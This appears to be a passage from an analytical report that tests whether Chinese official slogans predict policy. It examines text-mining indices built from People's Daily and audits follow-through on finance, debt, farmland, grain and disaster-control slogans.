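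The 2026 study campaign on the "correct view of performance" tried to address the problem by changing what officials aspire to. Cadres were told to judge their work by its lasting benefit to the public and to avoid showy projects that might win promotion. This approach is reasonable, since both Hebei's extra conversions and Linyi's closures looked like achievements to the officials responsible. But a study campaign does not by itself change how superiors compare counties, and it adds meetings and reports.

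There is little independent evidence that these drives against formalism work. The government can count documents and meetings, but offices can meet a quota by sending the same instructions under an informal heading or through a messaging group. Chinese officials and commentators call this danger "using formalism to oppose formalism". The Central Committee still listed formalism among serious faults in October 2026, after thirteen years of such efforts. This does not prove the drives have failed, since formalism might have been worse without them. Their effect is also hard to measure, because inspectors can check a county's environmental report against a monitor's readings but have no similar way to check whether officials are sincere.

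### "New quality productive forces"

A warning from top leaders may do little to slow a rush, as a recent economic slogan shows. Xi introduced "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) in September 2023 during a visit to Heilongjiang province. The phrase refers to growth driven more by innovation and advanced technology than by added labour and capital. In March 2024 the premier's annual report put it first among the government's tasks for the year.

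Local leaders could tell from the phrase that they should modernise, but not which industry each of them should choose. The safe choice was an industry that the centre had already praised. Xi saw the risk early, and that same March he told delegates from Jiangsu province not to rush in all at once, create bubbles or follow a single model. In July 2024 a plenum added "in line with local conditions" to the wording.

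A year later, Xi complained at a conference on cities that officials proposing projects always named the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power and new energy vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop in these directions.

Besides the slogan, local governments had other reasons to choose electric cars and AI. Both were attractive investments, and older industrial policies had favoured them for years. Xi's complaint shows that officials could repeat the approved caution about local conditions and still make the same choices as their neighbours, though it doesn't show how much money local governments wasted. A province that missed the next big industry would stand out more than one that joined many others in an overcrowded industry.

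## Can official wording predict policy? The statistical evidence

People remember the phrase "targeted poverty alleviation" because it became a nationwide campaign. Testing whether official wording predicts policy also requires looking at phrases that were never followed by policy, but hardly anyone writes case studies about those. A few researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using computers to analyse whole archives of newspapers and speeches.

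### What a fair test needs

To show that wording "reliably predicts" policy, a researcher would need four things:

1. A forecast made beforehand. It has to specify what will happen and by when, so that it can turn out wrong.
2. A base rate, meaning how often policy changes anyway. Someone who forecasts a dry day in the Gobi every morning will have an excellent record and no skill.
3. A count of the slogans that led nowhere. Ten successes mean one thing if leaders launched twelve slogans and another if they launched five hundred.
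4. A measure of action that does not come from the same propaganda. Otherwise the researcher may only be showing that early articles about a policy predict later articles about it.

For the measure of action, an observer can look for five signs of follow-through after a slogan appears:

- **A responsible agency.** A named body has to answer for the result, as the leading groups did in the poverty campaign.
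- **A target in officials' assessments.** Cadres who miss it lose bonuses or promotions.
- **A budget.** The money has to be new, since an office can easily relabel what it already spends.
- **A binding rule.** A law or regulation obliges someone to do something, which the development-and-security clause in the Data Security Law does not.
- **A penalty.** Somebody has actually paid a fine or lost a post.

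Officials can fake any of these signs, as they did with Chongqing's energy grades. But most take more money or effort than a sentence in a speech, so officials are less likely to produce them for problems their superiors do not care about.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst follows 100 policy problems and the leaders treat 20 of them as priorities. Before looking at any evidence, the analyst should give each problem a 20% chance of being a priority. Officials use a solemn phrase about 95% of the priorities, which is 19 problems, and about 90% of the other 80, which is 72. The analyst therefore hears the phrase about 91 problems, of which 19, or about 21%, are priorities. Hearing it raises the estimate by only about one percentage point because officials use the phrase almost as often for problems that aren't priorities.

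Now suppose a dedicated budget exists for half of the true priorities, or 10 problems, and for 5% of the others, or 4. Of the 14 problems with a budget, 10 are priorities, so finding a budget raises the estimated chance that a problem is a priority to about 71%. Officials use the phrase for nearly every priority, but they use it nearly as often for other problems, so its presence provides almost no information. Finding a budget is much more informative, even though half of the priorities don't have one.

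A second sign would raise the estimate again, but by less if both signs come from the same decision, as a new leading group and its budget often do. None of the studies below measures the real percentages for Chinese slogans, so the example shows only what would have to be true for a phrase to be useful evidence.

### The Policy Change Index

In *Reading China* (2018), the economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong used the page numbers of *People's Daily* instead of choosing phrases to track. The newspaper's editors put what matters most on the front page. If a model trained to identify front-page articles abruptly becomes more or less accurate, the editors' priorities have probably changed.

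Their data were 1,910,989 articles published between May 1946 and March 2019, of which 11.8% appeared on the front page. They calculated what they call the Policy Change Index for every quarter from 1951 onwards:

1. They take all the articles from the previous five years and set a fifth of them aside.
2. They use the rest to train a neural network to judge whether an article was on the front page. It works from the text and from a few other details, such as the article's length and how many articles the paper printed that day.
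3. They measure how well the network does on the fifth they set aside.
4. They apply the same network to the articles of the next quarter.
5. They subtract one score from the other and ignore the sign. The result is the index for that quarter.

Simple accuracy would be a poor score, because a network that never picked the front page would be right 88% of the time. Chan and Zhong use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the network's front-page picks that were correct) with recall (the share of real front-page articles that it found):

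F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A network that never picked the front page would score close to 0. One that found half of the front-page articles and was right about 60% of its picks would score about 0.55. If a hypothetical network scored 0.70 on the previous five years and 0.55 on the new quarter, the index would be 0.15. A value near zero suggests priorities are stable.

Both rises and drops in the score count as signals, though a drop is more intuitive. Between 1988 and 1992, reformers and conservatives in the leadership were fighting over the economy, and an article in favour of markets might reach the front page one day and not the next, so the network could not learn a clear rule. In the first quarter of 1993, the reformers' articles reached the front page much more consistently, the network did better than it had on the earlier years, and the index jumped. In early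 2004, the score fell. The network had learned to predict that articles about market reforms would be on the front page, but the editors had begun to put more articles there about the countryside, the social safety net and support for state firms.

The index shows only that something has changed. To find out what, Chan and Zhong drew samples of 75 articles from the groups that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly, and sorted them into topics using their own judgement. They already knew what had happened in 1993 and 2004, which may have influenced the sorting. The index is more objective than the sorting, because the page numbers are a matter of record and nobody has to decide in advance which words are important.

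### What it caught and what it missed

Chan and Zhong compared the index with a list of major events from standard histories. The index jumped months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the start of economic reform in 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown in reform that they date to 2005. It did not jump before the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the four trillion yuan stimulus of 2008, and it did not register the Tiananmen protests of 1989 or the pause in reform that followed.

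They give sensible reasons for the misses. Mao began the Cultural Revolution as a covert operation against rivals, the 2008 stimulus was a response to a foreign financial crisis, and on 4 June 1989 the newspaper printed a single article of barely a hundred words about the suppression. The method can therefore work only for changes that leaders want to advertise in advance, which are often not the ones outsiders most want to foresee.

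Some of the successes are also weaker than others. By Chan and Zhong's own chronology, Deng toured the south in early 1992 to revive reform, and the Party endorsed the slogan "Socialist Market Economy" that October. The index jumped in the following quarter, after the newspaper's headlines had already carried the news. The jump counts as a forecast only because Chan and Zhong date the policy change to November 1993, when the detailed programme came out.

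The 2004 jump looks better. It came in the first quarter, well before Hu Jintao first used the slogan "Socialist Harmonious Society" in September and seven quarters before the Party adopted the programme in October 2005. But the timing is uncertain, because Chan and Zhong's *The “Value” of Propaganda* puts the lead at five quarters, which would move the jump to the third quarter, when Hu first used the slogan.

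Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms. But they don't specify how high the index must go to count as a jump, or how long before an event a jump may come. Their chronology has 12 events in 273 quarters, so someone who forecast "no major change" every quarter would have been right about 96% of the time. About 29% of all quarters fall within the seven quarters before an event, so if a lead that long is acceptable, about 29% of randomly timed jumps would look like successful forecasts. Four or five well-timed jumps are better than that, but they are a small sample.

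### Did anyone test it on the future?

Every value of the index is, in a narrow sense, an out-of-sample test, because the network has not trained on articles from the quarter it classifies. The one leak is in the system Chan and Zhong used to turn words into numbers, which was trained on the newspaper's text from 1946 to 2017. The network's classification of articles from 1958 therefore relied partly on how editors used words decades later. Chan and Zhong acknowledge this and point out that a system trained only on early text would have worked less well.

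That test concerns page numbers, not the claim that a jump in the index predicts a change in policy. For the period before the paper's first version in October 2018, Chan and Zhong checked that claim against history they already knew. They also chose the five-year training period after trying others, although periods of two and ten years gave broadly similar results.

At least two forecasts have followed. In early 2019, when American negotiators were pressing China to shrink the state's role in its economy, the index rose, and the articles behind the rise favoured state firms and industrial policy. Chan and Zhong publicly predicted that Beijing would not give way on these points. According to the Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China’s Next Moves*, American experts and newspapers expected a deal, but the talks then collapsed.

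In 2020 the newspaper began to stress China's military power far more than usual. A few months later, Chinese jets were crossing the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese troops were confronting Indian troops on the two countries' border.

The trade forecast was specific, public and correct. It was also the safer prediction, since the Party has rarely given up control of the economy at a foreign government's request. The military forecast was much vaguer. The Mercatus Center, where Zhong has been a research fellow, describes it as a warning of possible aggression of some form, and so many events would fit that description that the forecast could hardly have failed. Both forecasts were judged by people close to the project, and two cases are too few to establish a track record.

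Outsiders would find it hard to build an index like the one in *PCI-China*. Chan and Zhong have made their code public but cannot release the newspaper articles, and they say that results will change as the models improve. An index whose past values can change needs an archive of what it showed at the time. When the index was launched, Mai reported in *Predicting Beijing’s thinking with the help of artificial intelligence and People’s Daily* that Xi's priorities had remained essentially the same since he took power. The April 2019 version of *PCI-China* shows a jump in early 2018. The two may be compatible, because Chan and Zhong thought the new articles mostly reinforced existing policy, but someone who relied on the index in 2018 would have had a different impression.

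### Forecasting a crackdown

In 2019 huge protests broke out in Hong Kong, and many people feared that Beijing would send in troops. In their next project, *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (2020), Chan and Zhong tried to forecast whether it would by comparing *People's Daily*'s coverage of the protests with its coverage of the Tiananmen protests thirty years earlier.

The researchers trained a network to estimate the dates of sentences from 155 articles published between 26 April and 4 June 1989, the day of the massacre in Beijing. It could do this because the newspaper's language grew steadily harsher over those weeks, and "demonstrators" became "rioters". The researchers then gave the network 314 articles about Hong Kong from 2019. Because it was trained only on text from 1989, it assigned each day's articles a date in that year. A date nearer 4 June was supposed to mean that a crackdown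 was nearer.

The reading peaked on 5 August 2019, when police held an anti-riot drill near the Hong Kong border. The network dated that day's articles to 26 May 1989, nine days before the Tiananmen massacre. By 14 October, after China and the United States had agreed to sign a first trade deal, the reading had fallen to 8 May 1989.

Chan and Zhong acknowledge that these dates are not probabilities. Only one such crackdown had happened, so they could not test whether the method would recognise another. They instead tested it on 77 articles about Hong Kong's 2014 protests, which ended without such a crackdown. The readings were lower and fell as the protests faded. This is reassuring, but one case cannot rule out the bias in the design. The network was trained on a sequence that ended in a massacre and had to place every article somewhere along it, with no example of a government that denounced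 protesters for months and then did something else.

In late May 2020, Beijing announced that it would impose a national security law on Hong Kong. Hui (2020), in *Crackdown*, called the outcome "Tiananmen 2.0" and wrote that China had crushed the city's freedom. The Party ended the movement through force of law and arrests, without soldiers shooting at crowds, so whether the crackdown was "Tiananmen-like" depends on what the term means. A forecast is testable only if the forecaster defines such terms beforehand.

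Close readers of official statements arguably did better, though only in retrospect. An article in *China Leadership Monitor* finds "tantalizing clues" to the security law in the previous three years of speeches and *People's Daily* commentaries, going back to a "bottom line" that Xi set out for Hong Kong in July 2017. According to the article, the Central Committee formally adopted the option of a security law at a plenum at the end of October 2019. The crackdown index was relatively low that September and October. It measured how angry the newspaper sounded about the protests, while the leaders were preparing a legal solution that didn't need angry coverage beforehand.

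### Larger collections of phrases

A recent doctoral dissertation studies formulations directly, which neither of Chan and Zhong's indices does. The researcher extracted more than 25,000 political catchphrases from 2.5 million ideological texts dating from 1921 to 2019, then used word embeddings, which represent each phrase as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, to measure the effect of changes in wording. Small changes could shift a phrase's ideological position considerably. In surveys, mainly political elites noticed such differences, and most of the public did not.

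This supports the Party's claim that exact wording matters, and it suggests that leaders can signal to one another in newspapers anyone can buy. But the measured shift is from one kind of wording to another, so it does not show that any ministry acted differently.

The list of 25,000 phrases may be the most useful part, because it should include phrases that failed. A researcher could randomly sample, say, 300 phrases that leaders introduced in a given decade and check each for the five signs of follow-through, which would give a base rate for follow-through. This would be slow, and much of the evidence on budgets and penalties would be missing for the earlier decades.

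Lim, Ito and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Agenda and Trajectory of the Xi Jinping Administration*, studied subjects instead of phrases. They collected 12,532 articles from an official database of Xi's speeches and activities between November 2012 and October 2022, and kept 9,016 after removing duplicates and very long or short items. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It produced about 25 policy agendas in three loosely connected clusters: foreign policy, domestic policy and responses to crises. The attention each agenda received changed markedly between Xi's first and second terms, and it changed most for agendas about how to carry out policy.

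Relations with developing countries and the governance of the world economy were among the most frequent subjects, but few people would conclude from this that they were Xi's highest priorities. The database includes the many ceremonial telegrams and press conferences required of a head of state, so how often Xi mentions a subject depends partly on his official duties. Lim and colleagues also found that relations with developing countries had weaker links to other agendas than broad themes such as socialism did. A topic model's results also depend on the researchers, who choose the number of topics and decide what each one means.

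Lim and colleagues set out to map attention and did not compare it with spending or results. In *Indexing China's Regime Politicization*, Zhang, He and Bian (2025) used two million *People's Daily* articles to score how politicised China was in each year from 1949 to 2023. They then used the score in a model of who joined the Party in four periods. This is a better test than comparing one set of articles with another, because Party membership is an outcome outside the text. But the Party controls both its newspaper and its admissions, so a change of line at the top could alter both in the same year. The newspaper's wording would then match the outcome without predicting it.

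### Matching words to money and smoke

A more direct test would use the annual work reports of premiers, governors and mayors. Researchers have often counted the share of a local report that deals with the environment, treated it as a measure of how seriously the government takes pollution, and compared it with spending or air quality. This method is attractive because every province and city issues a report in a similar format, giving researchers hundreds of comparable cases a year.

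Such a comparison can go wrong in several ways. The government presents its budget at the same annual session as its work report. If officials have already decided to spend more on clean air, the report will probably mention it, and its wording will "predict" spending that was settled before the speech. The central government may also have ordered both the wording and the spending. When Beijing sets every province a target for fine particles, mentions of clean air and spending on it are likely to rise together, and removing the mentions would not change the spending.

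Pollution also affects the wording. Suppose a city's fine-particle level is usually 60, rises to 80 in one windless winter and then returns to 60. After the bad winter, the mayor doubles the space given to clean air in the city's report. A researcher who compared that report with the following year's air would find that the extra words came before a 25% fall in pollution, even though the fall happened because the wind returned. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Officials in dirty cities tend to talk about pollution more than those in clean ones, so a comparison across cities in a single year could make the talk look harmful.

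A convincing study would follow the same cities over many years and test whether unusual wording came before unusual spending, after controlling for each city's earlier pollution and spending, the weather and any central targets. A case where the wording changed for an unrelated reason, such as a new speechwriter, would be an even better test. If spending did not change afterwards, the wording alone probably had little effect on it.

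MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, argues more modestly that the regular sequence of Party and government documents contains patterns that "reveal intent". This is plausible because a subject that moves from a Party decision to a five-year plan and then to the premier's list of tasks has passed several stages at which someone could have dropped it, and the later documents are more likely to name an agency or a number. But then much of the useful information comes from the tasks and numbers, and less from how often a phrase appears.

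### Counting "security"

Many people still count words. After the Party Congress of October 2022, Global Voices' *Explaining the 20th Congress of the Communist Party of China* (2022) cited an American think tank's count, in which uses of *anquan* (安全, "security") had risen from 54 to 91, as evidence of a growing focus on security. *Graphics* (2022), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, counted words in the English version of the Congress report and called the six most frequent, including "security", "a reasonable shorthand" for its content, despite the warning in *Study Times* against this method.

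David Bandurski points out in China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) that *anquan* means safety as well as security, so the 91 uses include passages on workplace accidents, reliable supply chains and international safety standards. The phrase for national security, *guojia anquan* (国家安全), is a better measure, and its use rose by 60%. The two reports were almost the same length, so length does not explain the increase.

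The crude count, which rose by 69%, was close in this case. Crude counts are much less reliable for other words, such as "democracy" (民主). Its characters occur in the name of "democratic centralism", which in practice means obedience to the leadership, and in a call for a more "democratic" international order, which is about American power. They also appear by accident in a phrase about the people's "main status" (人民主体地位), where 民 ends one word and 主 begins the next. A rise or fall in the total is therefore hard to interpret.

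The larger error is to infer a policy change from a word count. Ninety-one uses of a word cannot show whether its subject has more staff or money than before. China Leadership Monitor compared the 2022 report with the two before it and found that the rhetoric had escalated more than the policy had changed.

Party insiders seem to pay more attention to structure. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* describes a guide to the report's section on state security, written by Chen Xiangyang for readers in China. Chen argued that the Congress had made security more important to the Party's work as a whole. A whole section is probably better evidence than a word count. But Chen directs a research centre on national security that the Ministry of State Security funds and staffs, and had an obvious interest in presenting the field as important.

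Bandurski thinks the most revealing change in the 2022 Congress report was the disappearance of "political reform" (政治体制改革). The phrase had appeared in every Congress report since 1987, but the 2017 report used it only once, so a word count would show a drop of just one mention.

The phrase's disappearance was significant, but it came very late as a forecast. The phrase was still in the 2017 report, 28 years after the 1989 crackdown. A reader who took each appearance as a sign of coming political reform would have been wrong at seven Congresses in a row.

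### The market's "decisive role"

A phrase can also keep its prestige while policy moves away from what people thought it meant. In November 2013, a Party plenum upgraded the market's official role in allocating resources from a "fundamental role" (基础性作用) to a "decisive role" (决定性作用). According to Wang, the change was meant to rule out excessive state interference. Since a single word had changed in the most authoritative kind of document, this looked like an ideal case for predicting policy from official wording.

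According to Chan and Zhong's own chronology, many of the 2013 plenum's initiatives stalled in less than two years. In November 2015 the leaders turned to "supply-side structural reform", which aimed to cut excess capacity in industries such as steel and coal, and relied more on direct government orders than on competition. Chan and Zhong nevertheless count the plenum's announcements as a policy change, regardless of what became of them, and treat a jump in their index early in 2013 as a signal of that change.

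Xi's report to the 2022 Congress still said that the market should play the decisive role. In June 2025 the central authorities again promised to "deepen reform and broaden opening up", but China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, described their recent efforts to support private business as unconvincing. BTI, an international index of political and economic change, similarly reports that the government has had limited success in promoting the private sector while keeping state control.

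Foreign readers may have noticed only half of the formulation. The full 2013 version gives the market a decisive role and also calls for the government to "better play" its own role. A cadre who expanded a state firm could claim to be following the second half. Party media also explained at the time that the new wording described reform that built on the planned economy, not a direct move to a market economy. The leaders may therefore have done much of what they had said, and outsiders may have taken "decisive" too literally. The leaders may also have meant the word literally in 2013 and later changed their minds, and the wording alone can't show which explanation is right.

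The five signs would have given a more cautious, though imperfect, forecast. The reform programme had a responsible agency from the start, a central leading group headed by Xi. But it is much harder to think of a target for how decisive a county Party secretary should let the market be, or of an official who would lose a post for interfering with it. In 2025 private firms got a binding rule, the Private Economy Promotion Law, but China Brief lists it among the efforts that failed to convince.

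## Risk-prevention slogans in finance, food and disaster control

China's leaders talked about bottom lines and worst cases in finance, farming and disaster control years before they did so about AI. All three fields have budgets, laws and published audits, so an outsider can check each for the five signs of follow-through. Much of the evidence on what went wrong comes from the National Audit Office's *国务院关于2024年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (2025), the auditor general's yearly report to the legislature. The auditors work for the State Council, which may limit what they publish, but they have little reason to invent failures.

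### Shadow banking

Shadow banking is lending that escapes the ordinary rules for bank loans. A bank might, for example, sell its customers an investment product and pass the money to a property developer without recording a loan. According to China Daily, the sector grew by more than 20% annually for years after 2008.

In July 2017 Xi told a national conference on finance that preventing systemic risk was a permanent task, and announced a State Council committee to coordinate the work. That October the Party Congress made "prevent and defuse major risks" (防范化解重大风险) one of its three critical battles, and finance became the main focus. In 2018 the government merged the banking and insurance regulators. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Shadow Financing in China* credits the merger with clarifying which regulator was responsible for shadow lending and reducing duplicate rules.

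Binding rules and penalties also followed. The central bank tightened its requirements for asset managers, who handle most shadow banking business. In December 2017 the banking regulator fined China Guangfa Bank 722 million yuan over illegal guarantees for defaulted bonds.

Targets are harder to find. The South China Morning Post's *China estimates shadow banking worth US$12.9 trillion* noted that the regulator's report gave no numerical targets. The regulator first published criteria for what counted as shadow banking in December 2020, according to Caixin's *China Defines $13 Trillion Shadow Banking Sector* (2020). By then, officials had spent three years shrinking the sector.

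Chinese regulators did shrink shadow banking. By their broad measure, it fell from 100.4 trillion yuan at the start of 2017 to 84.8 trillion at the end of 2019, and from 123% of GDP to 86%. The assets fell by only 16%, so economic growth accounts for about half of the drop relative to GDP. A narrower measure, which covers riskier business such as trust loans and peer-to-peer lending, fell by 23% from its peak, according to China Daily. Figures from Australia's central bank, which use another definition, show a fall from over 60% of GDP to around 40%.

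The drive slowed lending overall. Total debt had risen steeply relative to GDP since 2008, but only slightly between 2017 and 2019. In 2019, banks disposed of 2 trillion yuan of bad loans and the number of peer-to-peer lending platforms fell by 76%, according to Xinhua's *China makes major progress in containing financial risks* (2020).

When the pandemic hit in 2020, the government wanted credit to flow again and gave asset managers until the end of 2021 to meet the new requirements. The rating agency Moody's estimated that shadow banking grew by 650 billion yuan in the first half of that year. Total debt also jumped. The leaders had accepted slower credit growth while the economy was doing well, but they relaxed the drive once it weakened.

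The financial crackdown fits the slogan, but its timing makes it weaker evidence that the slogan helps forecast policy. Shadow banking peaked at the start of 2017, about nine months before the Party Congress, so a reader who heard the slogan in October and expected a crackdown would have predicted one that had already begun.

### Local debt under the same slogan

Local governments borrow officially by selling bonds, up to a ceiling that the national legislature approves. They also have "hidden debt", which they usually borrow through companies they own and have promised to repay, but keep off their books. The risk drive covered hidden debt from the start. At the July 2017 conference, Xi warned local leaders that they would be accountable for this debt for life, even after changing jobs.

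All five signs are present. The Ministry of Finance is responsible, debt has a numerical ceiling, and the rules forbid new hidden borrowing. In 2024 the government let localities issue an extra 6 trillion yuan of bonds to replace hidden debt with official debt. They issued 2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). The ministry says the swap cut the average interest rate by more than 2.5 percentage points, which would save at least 50 billion yuan a year. It also publicised 12 cases in which the authorities held people to account for illegal borrowing or faking repayment.

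Some local governments kept taking on hidden debt anyway. Auditors examined nine provinces and found that five areas had taken on 5.9 billion yuan of it since March 2023 by telling state firms to pay for projects and promising to reimburse them. One of the five was Lanshan, the district of Linyi that had shut businesses indiscriminately to clean its air. It had a state firm advance 1.6 billion yuan for a university campus, then ran short of money, and part of the construction stopped. In Jinjiang, a city in Fujian, a government financing company borrowed about 1.5 billion yuan from nine charities, including an association that honours acts of bravery. Six areas claimed to have cleared 2.3 billion yuan of debt when they had only altered their ledgers, relabelled the debt as company debt or paid off old loans with new ones.

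These sums are tiny compared with 6 trillion yuan, so the drive may have prevented a lot of hidden borrowing, though nobody can measure how much. But it has not reduced what localities owe. Their official debt was 54.8 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, and the ceiling for 2026 is 63.2 trillion. Some of the increase is old hidden debt moving onto the books. The rest is new, because the centre also wants localities to invest. It approved 4.4 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds in 2025 and set the same limit for 2026. Instructions to county leaders to guard against debt and to build more can appear in the same budget report.

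Debt also reduces the money available for other priorities. In June 2026 auditors reported that dozens of counties had diverted nearly 28 billion yuan of agricultural funds to repay debts, support state firms and keep their offices running, according to Caixin's *China Audit Reveals Billions of Rural Funds Diverted for Local Debt* (2026). Officials were easing the risk from debt by taking money from food security, which is also on the leadership's list of risks.

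### The farmland red line

The best-known bottom line in Chinese policy is a minimum area of farmland. In its five-year plan for 2006–2010, China promised to keep at least 120 million hectares (1.8 billion *mu*). Premier Wen Jiabao told the legislature in March 2007 that China "cannot cross the line" (China Daily, *Report on the Work of the Government*, 2007). Four months later a minister called it "the high voltage line which nobody can touch" (Reuters, *China draws line in the sand to defend arable land*, 2007).

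China had become a net importer of food in 2004 and had lost 1.23 million hectares of farmland a year during the previous five-year plan, China Daily (2007) reported. AsiaNews' *China may soon not be able to feed itself, warns Wen Jiabao* put the remaining area at 122.6 million hectares. At that rate, farmland would have fallen to the line in about two years. To keep its promise, the government had to cut the annual loss by roughly two thirds, to less than 433,000 hectares.

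The land-use plan for 2006–2020 called 1.8 billion *mu* a "bottom line" and enforced it by making each province accountable for its share, according to UNEP's *Outline National Land Use Master Plan 2006-2020*. Economist Barry Naughton's *Strengthening the Center, and Premier Wen Jiabao* (2007) described closer central monitoring of local land use as part of a wider effort to strengthen central authority. Penalties were rare at first. AsiaNews reported 131,000 illegal land cases in one year and 3,593 people punished, about one for every 36 cases.

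The rules became more detailed over time. In 2016 the government set a higher floor for farmland of 124.3 million hectares, which the OECD also calls a red line. It told 2,887 counties to mark out the plots they would protect, which totaled 103 million hectares, according to China Daily's *China puts 103 mln hectares of farmland under permanent protection*. A Food Security Law took effect in June 2024. But the farmland rules did not all come from the slogan, because the first national regulations on protecting basic farmland date from 1994, as China Daily notes.

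By official figures, China has kept its farmland above the line. It had nearly 1.94 billion *mu* at the end of 2024, 28 million more than in 2020, according to Xinhua (2025). China has stayed above the line partly because a national land survey in 2009 found about 13.6 million hectares that earlier records had missed, five times the margin that had worried people in 2007. Recorded farmland later fell from about 135 million hectares at the end of 2016 to 129 million at the end of 2024, but another survey took place between those dates, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much farmland was lost.

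The farmland line is measured in hectares, so a poor field counts as much as a good one. *Rules to balance farmland protections, food security* (Li, 2025) reports that an official at the Ministry of Natural Resources admitted in 2025 that the protection system was too rigid and some protected land was fragmented or of low quality. The ministry responded with new rules that let localities keep a reserve of good land and swap it for protected plots.

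Auditors found worse problems when they examined a related programme to build "high-standard farmland", with irrigation and better soil. They checked 69 billion yuan of spending in 101 counties. Of these, 87 had reported plots that they had not built or that were not farmland, and 74 had chosen unsuitable sites, including nature reserves and land polluted by heavy metals. Two counties in Shandong had produced what the auditors called "bonsai", meaning projects for show. These counties dug 32 wells where there was already plenty of water, some of which ended up submerged. They also built 11 pumping stations so far above the river that the pumps could not reach it.

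### Grain reserves

Grain stocks are a simpler test because the central government pays for them directly. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* notes that stockpiling is also one of the few items the central budget lists separately. Outsiders can therefore follow it from year to year.

The 2026 budget sets aside 110.7 billion yuan for stockpiling grain, edible oils and other materials. The Ministry of Finance presents this as an 8.1% increase, measured against the 102.4 billion yuan the government spent in 2025. That spending was 77.7% of the amount budgeted, so the original 2025 budget must have been about 132 billion yuan, and the 2026 figure is 16% below it. The ministry attributes the underspending in 2025 mainly to its practice of taking back surplus funds.

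The 2024 audit shows how such a surplus can arise. The state grain company and the national reserves bureau could not complete that year's stockpiling tasks, but the Ministry of Finance left 17.65 billion yuan of related subsidies in the budget until the end of the year. An observer who judged follow-through by the budget alone would have overestimated how much was stockpiled.

### Disaster language

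At a Politburo study session on 28 April 2026, Xi applied the worst-case language to natural disasters. He told officials to "firmly establish bottom-line thinking and extreme-scenario thinking", according to CSIS's translation of the readout, *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo*. Extreme-scenario thinking (极限思维), the newer of the two phrases, means preparing for the most severe case one can imagine.

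Neither phrase was new or limited to disasters. At the four-day session on risk in January 2019, the senior leader Wang Huning gave hundreds of officials a long list of dangers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing tells cadres to prepare for the worst*. At a later meeting about inspections of state firms, the Politburo called for preparing for worst-case and extreme scenarios, according to Zheng's *Beijing keeps focus on security, corruption and ‘worst-case scenarios’*. In April 2025 a vice minister of commerce used both phrases about American tariffs, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’*. A listener could not have guessed from the phrases alone which of these fields would get a budget.

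The demand for prevention is older than this wording. In July 2016 Xi visited Tangshan, which an earthquake had destroyed forty years earlier, and called for a shift from disaster relief to prevention. He made the same shift the first of several demands in the April 2026 speech (Xi, 2026). The readout also criticised officials who still favoured relief over prevention, so the leadership did not think the shift was complete after ten years of repeating the demand.

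The new language soon appeared in a draft law. Xi's speech listed seven principles for disaster work, starting with the Party's leadership and ending with "social co-governance". In August 2026 the authorities released a draft law on preventing and controlling natural disasters for public comment. Article 4 repeats all seven principles in the same order and in nearly the same characters. The draft includes a chapter on legal liability, but none of it is binding until the legislature passes the law.

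### Disaster money and unfinished works

Disaster control already had an agency and a growing budget. The government created the Ministry of Emergency Management in 2018, and a 2022 national disaster-reduction plan credits this reform with improving coordination. Public spending on disasters and emergencies totaled 3.05 trillion yuan between 2019 and 2023 and grew 8.85% a year, according to Xinhua's *China beefs up fiscal support for disaster control, emergency management* (2024). Total government spending grew only about 4% a year over a similar period, judging by the Ministry of Finance's totals for successive five-year plans.

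Much of the money pays for people who respond to disasters. The National Fire and Rescue Administration (2026) plans to spend about 196 billion yuan this year, including 138 billion on basic running costs such as staff. China needs a large rescue force because it is so prone to floods and earthquakes, but this spending doesn't make floods less likely.

After severe summer floods in 2023, the central government issued an extra 1 trillion yuan of treasury bonds, of which about 353 billion went to reconstruction, disaster prevention and related work. Auditors examined 207 billion yuan of this money in 13 provinces and found 32.4 billion, or 16%, lying idle or diverted. Most of the idle money was for projects due between 2025 and 2028, but ten provinces had asked for all of it in 2024. Three provinces paid contractors early to pass checks on how fast they were spending. Others used disaster money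 to repay loans or pay for wages and basic services.

The same auditors also examined flood works on four major rivers. They blamed delays partly on projects that had no task list, specific measures or schedule:

- On the Yangtze, 350 projects to clear or improve embanked lowlands had missed their starting dates by September 2024. These areas had had 1,075 dangerous incidents since 2020.
- On the Yellow River, work had begun on only one of three new reservoirs meant to trap sediment. In one stretch, the main channel had lost 23% of its cross-section in four years.
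- On the Huai, planners were still studying the feasibility of three of the eight large reservoirs due by 2025.
- On the Hai, which drains much of the north around Beijing, officials were supposed to finish dredging 594 stretches of river by the end of 2015. In September 2024, 264 were unfinished.

The Hai River is the clearest case in this section of a slogan being repeated with little result. The dredging had a numerical target and a deadline, which passed before Xi spoke at Tangshan. For almost nine more years, officials heard that prevention came first, while 44% of the stretches remained to be dredged. The audit report does not explain the delay, which may have had practical causes such as land disputes or a shortage of local money. Whatever the cause, repeating the slogan evidently did not overcome it.

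Penalties tend to come after people have died. In July 2025 a record flood in Miyun, a district of Beijing, killed 32 people at a low-lying care home. Investigators found poor monitoring and warning, neglected patrols of the river embankments and weak supervision of the home, according to Xinhua's *Report on fatal flood disaster at Beijing elderly care center released* (2026). The authorities held 17 officials accountable and formally punished 15 of them. By contrast, the audit report's passage on delayed flood-control works names nobody. An official who delays a reservoir may have changed posts long before the flood it would have held back.

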